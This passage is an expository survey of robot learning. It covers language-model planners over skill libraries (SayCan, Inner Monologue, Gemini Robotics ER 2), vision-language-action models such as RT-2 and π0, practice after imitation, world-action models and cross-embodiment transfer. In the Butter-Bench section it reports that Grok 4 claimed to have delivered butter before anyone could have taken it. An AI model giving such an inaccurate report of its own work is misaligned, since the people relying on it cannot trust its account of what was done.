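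Success in a game therefore shows that an agent can recognise places and objects, find a route and pursue a goal through space. Many people doubted that a language model could do these things. Games also require some hand-eye coordination, since a player aiming at a moving enemy must keep adjusting the mouse, but they rarely require any control of force. Failure in a game also does no physical damage, whereas a robot that fell as often as the Minecraft agents died would soon be wrecked.

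A common argument is that simulated practice can still help train robots. Many robots already have a separate controller for walking, which accepts commands like "forward" and "turn left". Such a robot still needs the skill that games teach, and *SIMA 2* suggests that a game-playing agent might one day steer a real robot through a keyboard and mouse. Its experiments were all in virtual worlds, so this remains a proposal.

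Simulated practice can teach movement itself if the simulator computes forces and the policy controls each joint. Engineers often vary friction and weight at random during training so that the policy doesn't depend on exact values and is more likely to work on a real machine. Methods from games are useful here too. Takahashi (2026), in *Skild AI teaches S1 robot to play soccer*, reports that the robotics company Skild AI taught its robot the sport using self-play, in which an agent improves by competing against copies of itself. Soccer depends on balance and footwork, so this result is much stronger evidence that simulated practice can teach leg movement than that it can teach hand movement.

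## Language models as planners over ready-made robot skills

In 2022, Google researchers had a language model choose a robot's next step, such as "pick up the sponge", while a policy that engineers had already trained moved the arm. A fixed set of behaviours that a planner can call by name is a skill library.

The division of labour suited the language models of the time, which could describe almost any household chore but couldn't move a robot. In *Towards Helpful Robots*, Ichter and Hausman (2022) show how two models, on their own, answered a user who wrote "I spilled my drink, can you help?" GPT-3 suggested a vacuum cleaner, and FLAN, a Google model, apologised for the spill. Neither reply helps a one-armed robot in a kitchen with no vacuum cleaner. The models lacked grounding, the link between a symbol and the thing in the world that it stands for.

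### How SayCan chooses a step

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) proposed SayCan in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*. They defined 551 skills, such as picking up an object, going to the table or opening a drawer, and used the most dependable of them. Each skill has a policy that carries it out, a short text description, and an affordance score, which estimates how likely the skill is to succeed from the robot's current position.

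SayCan never lets the language model write freely. Instead, a program uses the model's next-token probabilities to score phrases that somebody else wrote. SayCan gives the model the user's request followed by "I would: 1." and computes how probable each skill's description is as the next words. It then multiplies this probability by the affordance score:

p(c_i | i, s, ℓ_π) ∝ p(ℓ_π | i) · p(c_π | s, ℓ_π)

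Here i is the instruction, s is the current state of the robot and its surroundings, and ℓ_π is the description of skill π. The first factor on the right is the language model's probability that the skill is a suitable next step, and the second is the probability that the skill will succeed. Their product is proportional to the probability that choosing the skill makes progress on the instruction, assuming a failed skill makes none.

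The affordance scores come from reinforcement learning in a simulator, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so a skill's expected reward equals its chance of success.

Suppose a user reports a spilled drink and the robot can't see a sponge. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Skill | Suitable next step | Can succeed now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
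| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |
| Find a coke can | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |

The language model rates picking up the sponge highest, but the robot would close its gripper on empty air. "Find a sponge" has the highest product, so the robot does that first. A web page for the project, also titled *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, shows the real system making the same choice for the same reason.

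SayCan then adds "find a sponge" to the text and scores every skill again. With a sponge in view, picking it up might get 0.80 from the language model and 0.85 for affordance, for a product of 0.68. The cycle repeats until "done" gets the highest score. In the real kitchen, the full plan was to find a sponge, pick it up and bring it to the user. The robot didn't wipe up the spill, and wiping isn't among the kinds of skill the paper lists.

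### The gap between planning and doing

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 requests, some of which took more than ten steps. Three people judged whether each plan would work and whether the robot completed the task, and at least two had to say yes for either to count as a success.

In a mock kitchen where the robot had learned its skills, SayCan chose the right steps for 84% of the requests and completed 74%. In a real office kitchen, it planned 81% correctly and completed 60%, a drop of 3 percentage points in planning and 14 in execution. The gap between planning and execution was widest for 15 plainly worded requests, such as "Move the rice chips to the far counter". In the real kitchen, SayCan planned 14 correctly and completed 7.

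On long tasks, though, the language model often stopped too early, for example after fetching one of two objects. It also had trouble with requests that ruled something out, such as one for a snack that isn't an apple. Replacing the main language model, PaLM, with FLAN lowered the share of tasks completed in the mock kitchen from 74% to 61%, although the skills stayed the same. So a better language model could make a robot more useful even if its movements didn't improve. The affordance scores mattered about as much, since planning success fell from 84% to 67% without them.

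### Feedback, code and images

SayCan adds each step to its text as though the step had worked, so if the sponge slips out of the gripper, the plan may continue without it. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) addressed this by reporting results to the language model in words. After each step, a program adds a sentence about whether the skill succeeded or which objects are visible, and the model then chooses what to do next. In one test, a robot failed to lift a purple block because the researchers had made it too heavy. When told this, the model proposed finding a lighter one.

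The researchers compared the two systems in 120 kitchen trials, and in some of them people deliberately made a skill fail. SayCan succeeded in 30.8% of the trials and Inner Monologue in 60.4%. On drawer tasks with interference, SayCan never succeeded, while Inner Monologue succeeded 44.4% of the time. However, a person described the visible objects in these trials. With only an automatic report of success or failure, Inner Monologue's overall success rate was 48.7%. Accurate feedback was valuable, but the robot could not yet produce all of it.

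SayCan's second weakness is that its skills have no adjustable settings. To move a can "a bit to the right", it needs a skill that does exactly that. *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) has the language model write a short Python program instead, so nobody has to train a separate skill for that movement. The program moves the gripper toward the can until it has hold of it, reads the gripper's position, adds 0.1 to one coordinate, moves the gripper there and opens it. The model can also write loops that keep checking the camera, such as one that drives the robot sideways until an apple comes into view.

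In simulated tests with unfamiliar kinds of instruction, these programs completed 80% of multi-step tasks, compared with 64% for a planner that wrote ordinary sentences. They completed 62% of unfamiliar tasks that required geometry, such as placing blocks in a diagonal line. A policy trained on 30,000 demonstrations completed almost none of either kind, but it completed 97% of the geometric tasks it had practised, compared with 89% for the programs.

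*Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes later systems that run such programs, monitor the results and revise the code. The programs still depend on ready-made functions for detecting objects and moving the gripper. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of code-writing models, calls physical grounding the central bottleneck, because code works in discrete symbols while a robot has to deal with continuous movement, contact and chance. For example, a can may slip even if the program specifies a shift of exactly ten centimetres.

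In all three systems the language model worked only from text. *PaLM-E* (Driess, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced a model that also took in images directly through an encoder, much as LLaVA did later that year. Its largest version had 562 billion parameters. The model's output was still text, and it relied on separate policies to carry out each step. On one table-top robot, PaLM-E wrote an instruction every second, and a smaller policy turned it into five movement commands a second. If somebody disturbed the blocks, the next picture showed the change and PaLM-E could revise its plan.

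PaLM-E also provides evidence that skills learned in one network can help one another. In a simulated stacking problem with only 320 examples per task, a version trained on that robot's data alone planned correctly about a third of the time. Adding web images, text and data from other robots raised this to about 75%. The improvement was in planning, since PaLM-E did not control the robot's movements.

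### Gemini Robotics ER 2

Companies still build robots this way. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026), many humanoids use one model to plan and another to control movement. The second is usually a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is trained on robot data and maps camera images and an instruction to movements. A VLA accepts instructions in ordinary language, so the planner no longer has to pick from a fixed list of skills.

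Google DeepMind released a planner of this kind, Gemini Robotics ER 2 (ER stands for "embodied reasoning"), on 30 July 2026. According to Google DeepMind's technical summary, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model takes in text, images, video and sound but outputs only text. To move a robot, it calls a VLA or another control program as a tool, as a chatbot might call a search engine. An earlier version, ER 1.5, could already do this in September 2025, as Byrne and Xia (2025) explain in *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5*.

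The main advance in ER 2 is its ability to watch continuous video while the robot works. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report two tests of this ability. In the first, the model correctly identified which fifth of a task the robot had reached 57.4% of the time. Guessing would give 20% if the five stages were equally common. In the second, it had to find the moment of an important event, such as when to stop pouring coffee. It scored 91.3%, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. That is accurate enough to decide when to start the next step, but a robot that stopped pouring a second late could overfill the cup.

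ER 2 can plan the next step while the current one is still running, which avoids the long pauses of earlier planners. It can also coordinate several robots on one task, which Google DeepMind demonstrated with the humanoid Apollo 2 and the Franka F3 Duo. In another demonstration, ER 2 directed Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot to fetch a snack. These demonstrations don't give a success rate for whole chores. Google DeepMind tells users not to rely on the model where a malfunction could injure someone.

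### How errors multiply

SiliconANGLE reports Google DeepMind's claim that the new models can automate chores with hundreds of steps. Long chores are hard because small failure rates compound. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and a single failure ruins the task, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. At 95% per step, a robot would complete a ten-step chore about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60) and a hundred-step chore less than 1% of the time.

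Retrying failed steps greatly improves these odds. If the planner notices every failure and can repeat a step once, with the same 95% chance of success, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time. Ten steps then succeed about 98% of the time, and 200 steps about 61% of the time. ER 2's ability to track progress matters so much because the planner has to notice a failure before it can retry. If it notices only four failures in five, the ten-step figure drops to about 89%.

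In *Evaluation of Habitat Robotics using Large Language Models*, Li, Hamilton and colleagues (2025) found that retries helped models complete tasks in a simulated household. OpenAI's o3-mini completed 86% to 92% of the tasks, although only 77% to 81% of its decisions succeeded. If one failure had ended the attempt, a task requiring eight decisions, each with a 78% chance of success, would have been completed only 14% of the time. The models often tried to pick up an object from too far away, but the simulator reported the problem and they moved closer.

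Failures are harder to recover from in the real world. A robot can't retry with a cup it has broken, and repeating a step doesn't help when the policy fails for the same reason every time. The simulator also left out motor control, so a robot that stood close enough to an object could always pick it up.

### Butter-Bench: the planner without the hands

In *Butter-Bench* (October 2025), Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues at the company Andon Labs tested whether planning is the solved half of the problem. They gave language models control of a small wheeled robot with a camera and no arms, and asked them to deliver butter in a real building. The models chose from simple actions such as driving forward, turning, taking a photograph, going to a point on a map and sending a message. The robot didn't need a VLA because the task involved no grasping.

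Six models each attempted every task five times. Three people did the same tasks through a web page with the same tools, without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand.

| Task | Best score by any model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Find the packages near the exit | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds butter | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the user has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 100% |
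| Wait until the user confirms taking the butter | 20% | 67% |
| Split a long route into short stages | 60% | 100% |
| Make the whole delivery | 40% | 100% |

The best single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 40%, compared with 95% for the people. Many failures showed a lack of common sense. Grok 4 reported that it had delivered the butter and returned to its charger six seconds later, before anyone could have taken it. Claude Opus 4.1 turned back and forth to see a bag better, then wrote that it was lost. Even its 60% for route planning was probably luck, according to Sharrock and colleagues, because the models kept choosing points in a straight line through walls.

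Gemini Robotics ER 1.5 averaged only 27%, despite its extra training for robots. Sharrock and colleagues conclude that such training doesn't improve practical intelligence. That is a lot to conclude from this comparison, since ER 1.5 may have started from a smaller model than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The samples are also small (a score of 40% on one task means two successes in five attempts), but the gap between 40% and 95% is too large to be due to chance. All six models date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the models of late 2026 plan.

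### Skills that nobody has built

Even a perfect planner would be limited by the skills it can call. Ahn and colleagues wrote that SayCan's main bottleneck was the range and quality of its skills, and Huang and colleagues said the same of Inner Monologue.

To add drawers to SayCan, Ahn and colleagues had to supply skills for opening and closing them, the matching affordance scores and one example of a drawer plan for the language model. SayCan then planned all 21 drawer requests correctly but completed only 33% of them, because the robot's policy for operating the drawers kept failing.

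A VLA makes the list of skills open-ended, but the planner can still request a movement that the VLA can't perform. Sharrock and colleagues noted in 2025 that the robotics company Figure used a planner with only 7 billion parameters. They took this as a sign that demonstrations such as folding clothes and unloading dishwashers depended more on the quality of the movements than on reasoning. Williams likewise describes generating movements as the bigger obstacle for many real tasks in the years after SayCan.

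## How a vision-language-action model turns images and words into movement

Developers usually build a vision-language-action model (VLA) by taking a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, and training it further on robot demonstrations. A vision-language model normally outputs words, so developers also need a way to make it output movements. The two main methods differ in speed and smoothness.

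### From camera to command

The robotics company Physical Intelligence announced a VLA called π0 in October 2024. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, describe how it processes an observation:

1. Two or three cameras photograph the scene, and an image encoder turns each picture into vectors.
2. PaliGemma, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, processes these vectors together with the instruction.
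3. A smaller network called the action expert, with 300 million parameters, takes in the joint angles and draws on PaliGemma's internal results at every layer.
4. The action expert outputs an action chunk of 50 movements.

Each movement is a list of 18 numbers, enough for the largest robot in the training data, which has two arms, two grippers, a wheeled base and a torso that moves up and down. For smaller robots, the unused numbers are zero, so one network can train on many robot bodies.

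### RT-2: movements written as tokens

Google's RT-2, from July 2023, had no action expert. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) turned each step of a robot demonstration into a question about a picture: what action should the robot take to carry out the instruction? The answer was a string of eight numbers, as in the earlier example.

Each number except the stop flag stands for one of 256 equal bins. If the gripper can move up to 5 centimetres left or right in one step, each bin is about 0.4 millimetres wide. In that case, 128 means almost no sideways movement and 91 means about 1.4 centimetres to the left.

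Brohan and colleagues built RT-2 from two vision-language models, PaLI-X and PaLM-E. PaLI-X already had a token for every whole number up to 1,000, so they used those tokens to represent the action bins. PaLM-E didn't, so they reassigned its 256 rarest tokens to the bins. While the robot was working, a program blocked every token that wasn't a valid action, so the model couldn't answer with a sentence.

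They also kept web images and text in the training mix to preserve what the model had learned from them. Robot examples made up about half of the mix for the PaLI-X version and two thirds for the PaLM-E version.

### What web knowledge added to RT-2

The demonstrations from Google's kitchens covered only a few skills: picking objects up, moving them next to others, standing them upright, knocking them over, putting them into containers or taking them out, and opening and closing drawers. Google had already used these demonstrations to train RT-1 (2022), a transformer with 35 million parameters that did not start from a vision-language model, so comparing it with RT-2 gives some idea of what web knowledge contributes. Brohan and colleagues ran about 6,000 trials across all their experiments.

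| Success rate | RT-1 | RT-2 from PaLI-X (55 billion parameters) | RT-2 from PaLM-E (12 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 92% | 91% | 93% |
| Unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms | 32% | 62% | 62% |
| Instructions that needed knowledge from outside the robot data | 17% | 60% | 40% |

The last row includes requests to push a can onto a picture of a heart, to move an apple to a cup of the same colour, and to take a can to a photograph of Taylor Swift. No demonstration had shown a robot doing these things. Web knowledge made no difference on familiar tasks.

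RT-2 is far larger than RT-1, so size could also explain the improvement. To test this, Brohan and colleagues trained a version with 5 billion parameters from scratch on the robot data. It succeeded at only 9% of the unfamiliar tasks, compared with 42% for a network of the same size that started from PaLI-X. Size alone didn't help, although a network that large has little chance of learning well from so few demonstrations. Continuing to train on web data alongside the robot data raised the success rate of the 5-billion-parameter version by 2 percentage points and that of the largest version by 11.

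However, web knowledge did not give the robot any new movements. RT-2 could take a can to Taylor Swift because it had learned to carry cans, and the web data allowed it to recognise her. It did poorly at wiping with a towel, using tools, folding and picking up objects by the handle. In a separate test of pushing objects around a table, RT-2 pushed the correct pen, but the pen rolled off the edge. Brohan and colleagues think the robot gained no new movements because the demonstrated skills varied too little, so their result doesn't show that web data could never help with movement.

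They also trained one version to write a short plan before its action. Given the instruction "I'm hungry", it wrote a plan to pick up a chocolate bar, then the eight numbers. One network now did both of SayCan's jobs, choosing a step and carrying it out. They showed examples but reported no success rate.

The main practical drawback of RT-2's method is that it is slow, because the network produces its tokens one after another. OpenVLA, an open model from 2024 with 7 billion parameters, has the same limitation and outputs a single movement at a time. At one token per number, a chunk of 50 movements for a two-armed robot that needs 14 numbers per movement would require 700 tokens. In January 2025, Physical Intelligence introduced FAST, a more compact way to write chunks as tokens, and reported that it made training five times faster.

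### π0: turning noise into a movement

π0 produces all the numbers in a chunk together, by a method called flow matching. It starts with random numbers in place of the 50 movements and adjusts them in ten small steps until they form a usable chunk. Diffusion models make pictures in a similar way.

For training, a program takes a real chunk A from a demonstration and a set of random numbers ε of the same size. It picks a value τ between 0 and 1 and blends the two:

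A^τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

The blend is pure noise when τ is 0 and the real movement when τ is 1. The network v_θ receives the blend and the observation o, and has to predict the direction from the noise to the movement, which is A − ε. Training minimises the average squared error:

L(θ) = E‖v_θ(A^τ, o) − (A − ε)‖²

Here E is the average over demonstrations, noise and values of τ. (Black and colleagues print the target as ε − A, but their own rule for generating movements requires the opposite sign.)

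For example, if one number in the chunk has a demonstrated value of 0.6 and noise of −0.4, and τ is 0.25, the blend is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × (−0.4) = −0.15. The correct direction is 0.6 − (−0.4) = 1.0. If the network predicts 0.8, the squared error is 0.04.

To generate a movement, the program starts from fresh noise and repeats one update ten times:

A^(τ+0.1) = A^τ + 0.1 · v_θ(A^τ, o)

This procedure lets the arm choose a side when a bottle stands in front of the cup. Suppose half of the demonstrations go left (−1) and half go right (+1). A network trained to predict the movement directly, with a similar squared error, would output 0, the average of the two, and the arm would hit the bottle. The table shows what a perfectly trained flow-matching network does if the noise is 0.30.

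| τ | Current value | Predicted direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | −0.21 |
| 0.4 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 1.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.58 | 2.10 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | (finished) |

Early on, the value is almost all noise and both routes are still possible, so the network moves it towards the middle. As τ grows, a value slightly above 0 becomes much more likely to have come from a demonstration that went to the right, and the network moves it the rest of the way to +1. Starting from −0.30 would lead to −1. The random start therefore determines which of the two routes the arm follows.

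Flow matching is also fast. On a consumer graphics card, π0 takes 14 milliseconds to encode three images, 32 to process the observation and 27 for all ten updates, a total of 73. The large network runs once per chunk, and only the small action expert has to run again for each update.

Black and colleagues trained π0 on about 10,000 hours of their own robot data, plus public data. In ten attempts per task, it was almost perfect at folding shirts that started flat and at clearing simple tables. It did far better than OpenVLA trained on the same data. OpenVLA had less training, but a version of π0 with no more training also beat it. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of flow matching and action chunks, because π0 used both and OpenVLA used neither.

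Harder jobs still required fine-tuning on anywhere from five to more than 100 hours of demonstrations. Black and colleagues argue that the mistakes and recoveries in the large, messy first-stage dataset help the robot when it drifts off course, while the smaller, cleaner fine-tuning dataset teaches it to work fluently.

### Why chunks, and why two speeds

π0 takes 73 milliseconds per run, so it can run at most 13 times per second, but many of its robots need 50 commands per second. It therefore produces movements in chunks. A chunk of 50 movements lasts one second on such a robot, which carries out the first 25 and then switches to a new chunk based on a new picture. As a result, the robot may take half a second to react when something moves.

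Another common argument for chunks is that making fewer separate decisions gives small errors fewer chances to build up. A five-minute job takes 15,000 commands at this rate, but only 600 chunks. Chunks can also be inconsistent where they meet. When Black and colleagues averaged overlapping chunks, the robot performed worse. In June 2025 Physical Intelligence introduced a system designed to keep large VLAs precise and fast despite such delays.

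The robotics company Figure dealt with slow reactions by using two networks that run at different speeds. *Helix*, a VLA for humanoids that Figure announced in February 2025, pairs a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model with an 80-million-parameter policy. The large network runs seven to nine times per second and condenses the scene and the instruction into a single vector, which it passes to the small one. The small network also receives the camera images directly, and outputs 200 commands per second for the robot's wrists, fingers, torso and head, which have 35 degrees of freedom in total.

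If someone nudges the cup, the small network can adjust the hand before the large one finishes its next run. Passing a vector is also more flexible than having a planner pick from a list of skills, because a vector can carry details that have no name. Figure trained the two networks together, so that errors in movement also changed what the large network put in the vector. During training, it gave the large network slightly older images than the small one, to match the delay on the real robot.

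NVIDIA's humanoid model from March 2025, described in *GR00T N1* (2025), has a similar pair of networks. The large network is still as slow as before, so a robot that misunderstands its instruction or picks the wrong object can take longer to correct itself. Figure reported that its robots picked up thousands of unfamiliar household items after about 500 hours of demonstrations, but gave no success rates.

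π0 also had no memory, since its observation includes only the current pictures. If a cupboard door is closed, nothing in the picture shows whether the robot has already put the cup inside. In March 2026 Physical Intelligence added short-term and long-term memory to its models for tasks that last more than ten minutes.

### Practice after imitation

Even with a better output method, a policy that only imitates can at best match its demonstrations. When describing a later model, Physical Intelligence wrote that it is fairly easy to get a VLA to succeed some of the time but hard to make it succeed reliably. Simply training the robot to copy its own attempts would teach it to repeat its errors.

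Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe how RECAP, which the company developed, calculates the advantage of each action. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. A second network, the value function, then learns to estimate how many steps remain until success, expressed as a negative number. The formula is

advantage = rewards over the next N steps + new value − old value

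The robot loses one point for each step. Suppose the value function estimates that the robot is 100 steps from finishing, a value of −100. Ten steps later, it estimates 80 steps to go. The advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10, because the robot made 20 steps' worth of progress in 10 steps. If the robot had dropped the cup and the new estimate were 130 steps, the advantage would be −10 − 130 + 100 = −40.

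A program then labels each action in the data "Advantage: positive" if its score is above a threshold for that task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. Movements made by a person who took over to correct the robot are always labeled positive. The VLA trains on all the labeled actions. When the robot is working, its input includes the positive label, so it produces actions like those labeled positive in training. Bad attempts are still useful because they teach the model what to associate with the negative label.

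In the November 2025 tests, the final model succeeded more than 90% of the time at making espresso, at folding T-shirts and shorts, and at most stages of assembling boxes. Its success rate at folding more varied laundry, which the researchers measured on button-up shirts, remained below 90%. In one demonstration, the robot made espresso for 13 hours.

In a further experiment, the robot successfully folded 50% more T-shirts and shorts per hour after two rounds of 300 attempts with no human corrections. In another, the researchers laid a shirt out in a way that often led the earlier policy to fold it with the collar face down. Two rounds of 600 attempts raised the success rate to 97%.

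People still had to judge the attempts, step in when needed and reset the scene. The robot did little deliberate exploration and found new ways of doing things only through random variation and human corrections, so RECAP is better at making a half-learned skill reliable than at discovering a new one.

RECAP retrains the whole model, which is slow. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (March 2026) describes a quicker method for the few seconds of a task that need the most precision. The VLA summarises its internal state in a single vector, called an RL token. A much smaller network uses this token to adjust the movements the VLA proposes. This network is small enough to update hundreds of times per second while the robot practises.

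The company tested the method on driving a tiny screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in a network cable and a power cord. The original VLA could usually pick up the screwdriver but had trouble lining up the tip with the screw, which must be done to within a millimetre. Practice made the most precise stages up to three times faster.

With the network cable, the typical attempt fell from 228 time steps to 66, compared with 146 for people operating the robot remotely. Half of the final attempts were faster than any human demonstration in the data. The robot needed only 15 minutes of practice data, though the session took two hours, including resetting the scene.

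This is good evidence that imitation doesn't cap a robot's speed, but weaker evidence of general dexterity, because the small network practised one stage of one task at a time.

### Predicting the video along with the movement

Neither kind of practice directly addresses RT-2's inability to make new movements. Kadam and Parsa discuss an argument that the vision-language models behind VLAs learn about objects from still images with text, so robot actions are the VLAs' only training signal about physics. A photograph can show what a shoelace looks like, but not how it slides when somebody pulls one end.

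A world-action model starts from a video generator instead. It predicts what the camera will record over the next moments and the movements that will make this happen. DreamZero, which NVIDIA released in February 2026, is an example with 14 billion parameters. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, divide its job into two parts:

p(o′, a | o, c, q) = p(o′ | o, c, q) · p(a | o, o′, q)

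Here o is the video so far, o′ is the video to come, c is the instruction, q is the joint state and a is the chunk of movements. The first factor on the right is the probability of a particular future video, given the instruction. The second is the probability of the movements, given that future. One network learns both, but it has a head start on the first because it has already trained on a huge amount of web video. It needs robot data mainly to learn which movements go with which pictures.

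Both the video and the movements cover 1.6 seconds. After the robot acts, the program replaces the predicted frames with real ones from the camera, so mistakes in the video don't build up from one chunk to the next.

Ye and colleagues trained DreamZero and two leading VLAs on the same data, about 500 hours of varied work by a two-armed robot. They then tested all three models in unfamiliar places with unfamiliar objects, with 80 attempts per model in each row of the table.

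| Average progress through the task | DreamZero | Best VLA with earlier robot training | VLAs without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the training data | 62.2% | 27.4% | Near zero |
| Tasks missing from it, such as ironing and untying shoelaces | 39.5% | 16.3% | Under 1% |

These figures include credit for partly finished tasks, so they are higher than success rates would be. On a different robot arm, DreamZero averaged 49% progress on unfamiliar tasks but completed only 22.5% of them. The two VLAs completed 12.5% and 7.5%. Both VLAs often reached for an object and tried to grasp it regardless of the instruction, which earned them some credit.

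DreamZero's advantage was smaller when all the models had been fine-tuned for the particular task. It was then about as good as the best VLA at folding shirts and clearing tables, and better at packing fruit. Its advantage is therefore greatest on unfamiliar tasks, where RT-2 was weakest, although DreamZero still failed at most of them.

Most of its failures began in the predicted video. If the video showed the gripper going to the wrong place, the robot went there. Ye and colleagues expect better video generators to lead directly to better robots. In their tests, a version with 14 billion parameters averaged 50% progress on simple tasks, compared with 21% for a version with 5 billion. The smaller version more often produced videos with things that weren't there.

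Predicting video also takes a lot of computation. An unoptimised DreamZero needed 5.7 seconds per chunk, too long to control a robot. The researchers reduced this to 0.15 seconds, partly by training the model to choose movements while the video was still mostly noise. Even so, it needed two data-centre chips to run seven times per second, while some VLAs ran more than 20 times per second on consumer hardware. Its memory covered only about six seconds, and it had trouble with tasks that need accuracy finer than a centimetre, such as putting a key in a lock.

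Developers can also train an ordinary VLA to predict the future. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) compared several ways of doing so. Models that predicted the future did better than those that predicted only actions in several kinds of test, especially on long tasks and in scenes with moving objects, though no design was best in every test. Developers can therefore get the benefit of prediction without starting from a large video generator, which may make it practical for robots that have to run their models on onboard hardware.

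## Whether skill carries over to new robots, rooms and objects

The work on Gato left open whether the skills in one network help one another, and the same question applies to a VLA that controls many kinds of robot. Researchers use the term cross-embodiment transfer when training on one robot improves a model's performance on another.

Four things can change after training: the object, the room, the task and the robot's body. Suppose a robot has learned to put a particular cup on a particular shelf. Its owner might then give it an unfamiliar mug, move it to another kitchen, ask it to pour from the cup, or load its policy onto a different robot. The evidence for transfer is much stronger for some of these changes than for others.

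### Fitting different bodies into one training set

Robots differ in how many joints they have and how far each one moves, so developers need a common format to combine data from different robots. One option is to record only what the gripper does. In *Open X-Embodiment*, O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) converted each robot's actions into the seven numbers described earlier, which cover the gripper's shift, rotation and opening. They also kept one camera view from each dataset.

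O'Neill and colleagues only roughly standardized this seven-number format across robots. They did not standardize which direction counts as forward, or whether the numbers are positions or speeds. The same seven numbers can therefore move two robots quite differently, and the network has to infer from the picture which robot it is controlling.

Padding the list of actions with zeros, as π0 does, lets one network control the joints of different robots directly. π0's successor, π0.5, does the same, and a label in the prompt specifies whether the numbers are targets for the joints or for the gripper. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, also rescaled each number so that nearly all of its values in a dataset fall between −1 and 1:

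scaled value = 2(x − q₁) / (q₉₉ − q₁) − 1

Here x is the original value, and q₁ and q₉₉ are the values that 1% and 99% of the dataset fall below. If a small arm's sideways movements mostly range from −2 to 2 centimetres and a large arm's from −10 to 10, an output of 0.5 moves the small arm 1 centimetre and the large one 5.

NVIDIA's GR00T N1 instead has a shared network between input and output layers that are separate for each body. The shared network can learn what makes a good grasp, and each output layer turns this into commands for that body's joints. But a new robot needs a new output layer, which is useless until somebody trains it on data from that robot.

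### Pooled data from 22 robots

The Open X-Embodiment dataset contains over a million recordings of 22 robots. O'Neill and colleagues assembled it from 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories. Their experiments used data from only nine robot arms, because the rest of the data arrived later. They trained Google's RT-1 and RT-2 on the pooled data to produce RT-1-X and RT-2-X, and ran 3,600 trials on six robots.

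Pooling helped most where data was scarce. RT-1-X beat the dataset creators' own models on four of five small datasets, and its average success rate across the five was 50% higher in relative terms. On large datasets, the same network did worse when trained on pooled data than on data from one robot.

| Success rate | RT-1, one robot's data | RT-1-X, pooled data | RT-2-X, pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
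| WidowX arm at Stanford | 40% | 27% | 50% |
| WidowX arm at Berkeley | 30% | 27% | 30% |
| Google's robot | 92% | 73% | 91% |

O'Neill and colleagues conclude that RT-1-X, with 35 million parameters, was too small to absorb so much varied data. RT-2-X made up the loss in performance, but it has 55 billion parameters, so its advantage over RT-1 at Stanford could come from its size or web knowledge as well as from pooling data. Pooling brought no gain on Google's robot, since RT-2 had already reached 91% on familiar tasks without it.

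A different test gives much clearer evidence of transfer. O'Neill and colleagues had Google's robot attempt skills that appeared in the WidowX robot's data but not in its own. RT-2 succeeded 27.3% of the time and RT-2-X 75.8%. When they retrained RT-2-X without the main WidowX dataset, its success rate fell to 42.8%. Training on recordings of one arm had therefore improved the performance of a different arm. They did not test robots missing from the training data, and they had no rule for predicting when pooling data from different robots would help.

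### New rooms and new objects

Homes are a harder test than laboratories because the furniture, lighting and objects all change at once. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model, announced in April 2025, learned from about 400 hours of recordings of wheeled, two-armed robots doing chores in about 100 homes. In the first stage of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, such as other robots and the web. In three real homes that were not in its training data, the model could do chores such as putting dishes in the sink and clothes in a laundry basket.

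To measure how much variety matters, Black and colleagues trained versions of the model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, keeping the number of distinct examples the same. They scored each version in mock kitchens and bedrooms on four chores, including making a bed. Scores generally rose with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as one that had also trained in the test rooms, so working in unfamiliar rooms hardly lowered its scores.

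This is strong evidence that skill transfers to new rooms, though only for chores the model had been trained on elsewhere. The scores also included credit for partly finished chores.

Black and colleagues then removed one source of training data at a time and asked the robot to put a named object in a drawer or sink. Physical Intelligence's post about the model, *π0.5* (2025), gives the success rates.

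| Data removed | Familiar kinds of object | Unfamiliar kinds of object |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 94% |
| Web images and text | 82% | 74% |
| Various robots, mostly in laboratories | 67% | 49% |
| Fixed arms in many homes | 57% | 31% |

The two columns come from different tests, so the 94% doesn't mean that unfamiliar objects were easier. Web data helped only with objects that the robot data lacked, such as funnels and safety goggles. Data from other robots mattered in both tests. Without data from the fixed arms, the robot chose the correct unfamiliar object 33% of the time, not far above the roughly 20% that Black and colleagues expected from a policy that could not understand the request. The fixed arms were easy to carry and had been used in more homes, so part of the drop came from training on fewer homes. Even so, their data could help only if skill carried over from one robot body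 to another.

The evidence that skill carries over to new objects is also strong, if the robot can pick them up in an ordinary way. π0.5 had persistent trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, whose shapes can require new movements.

### New bodies

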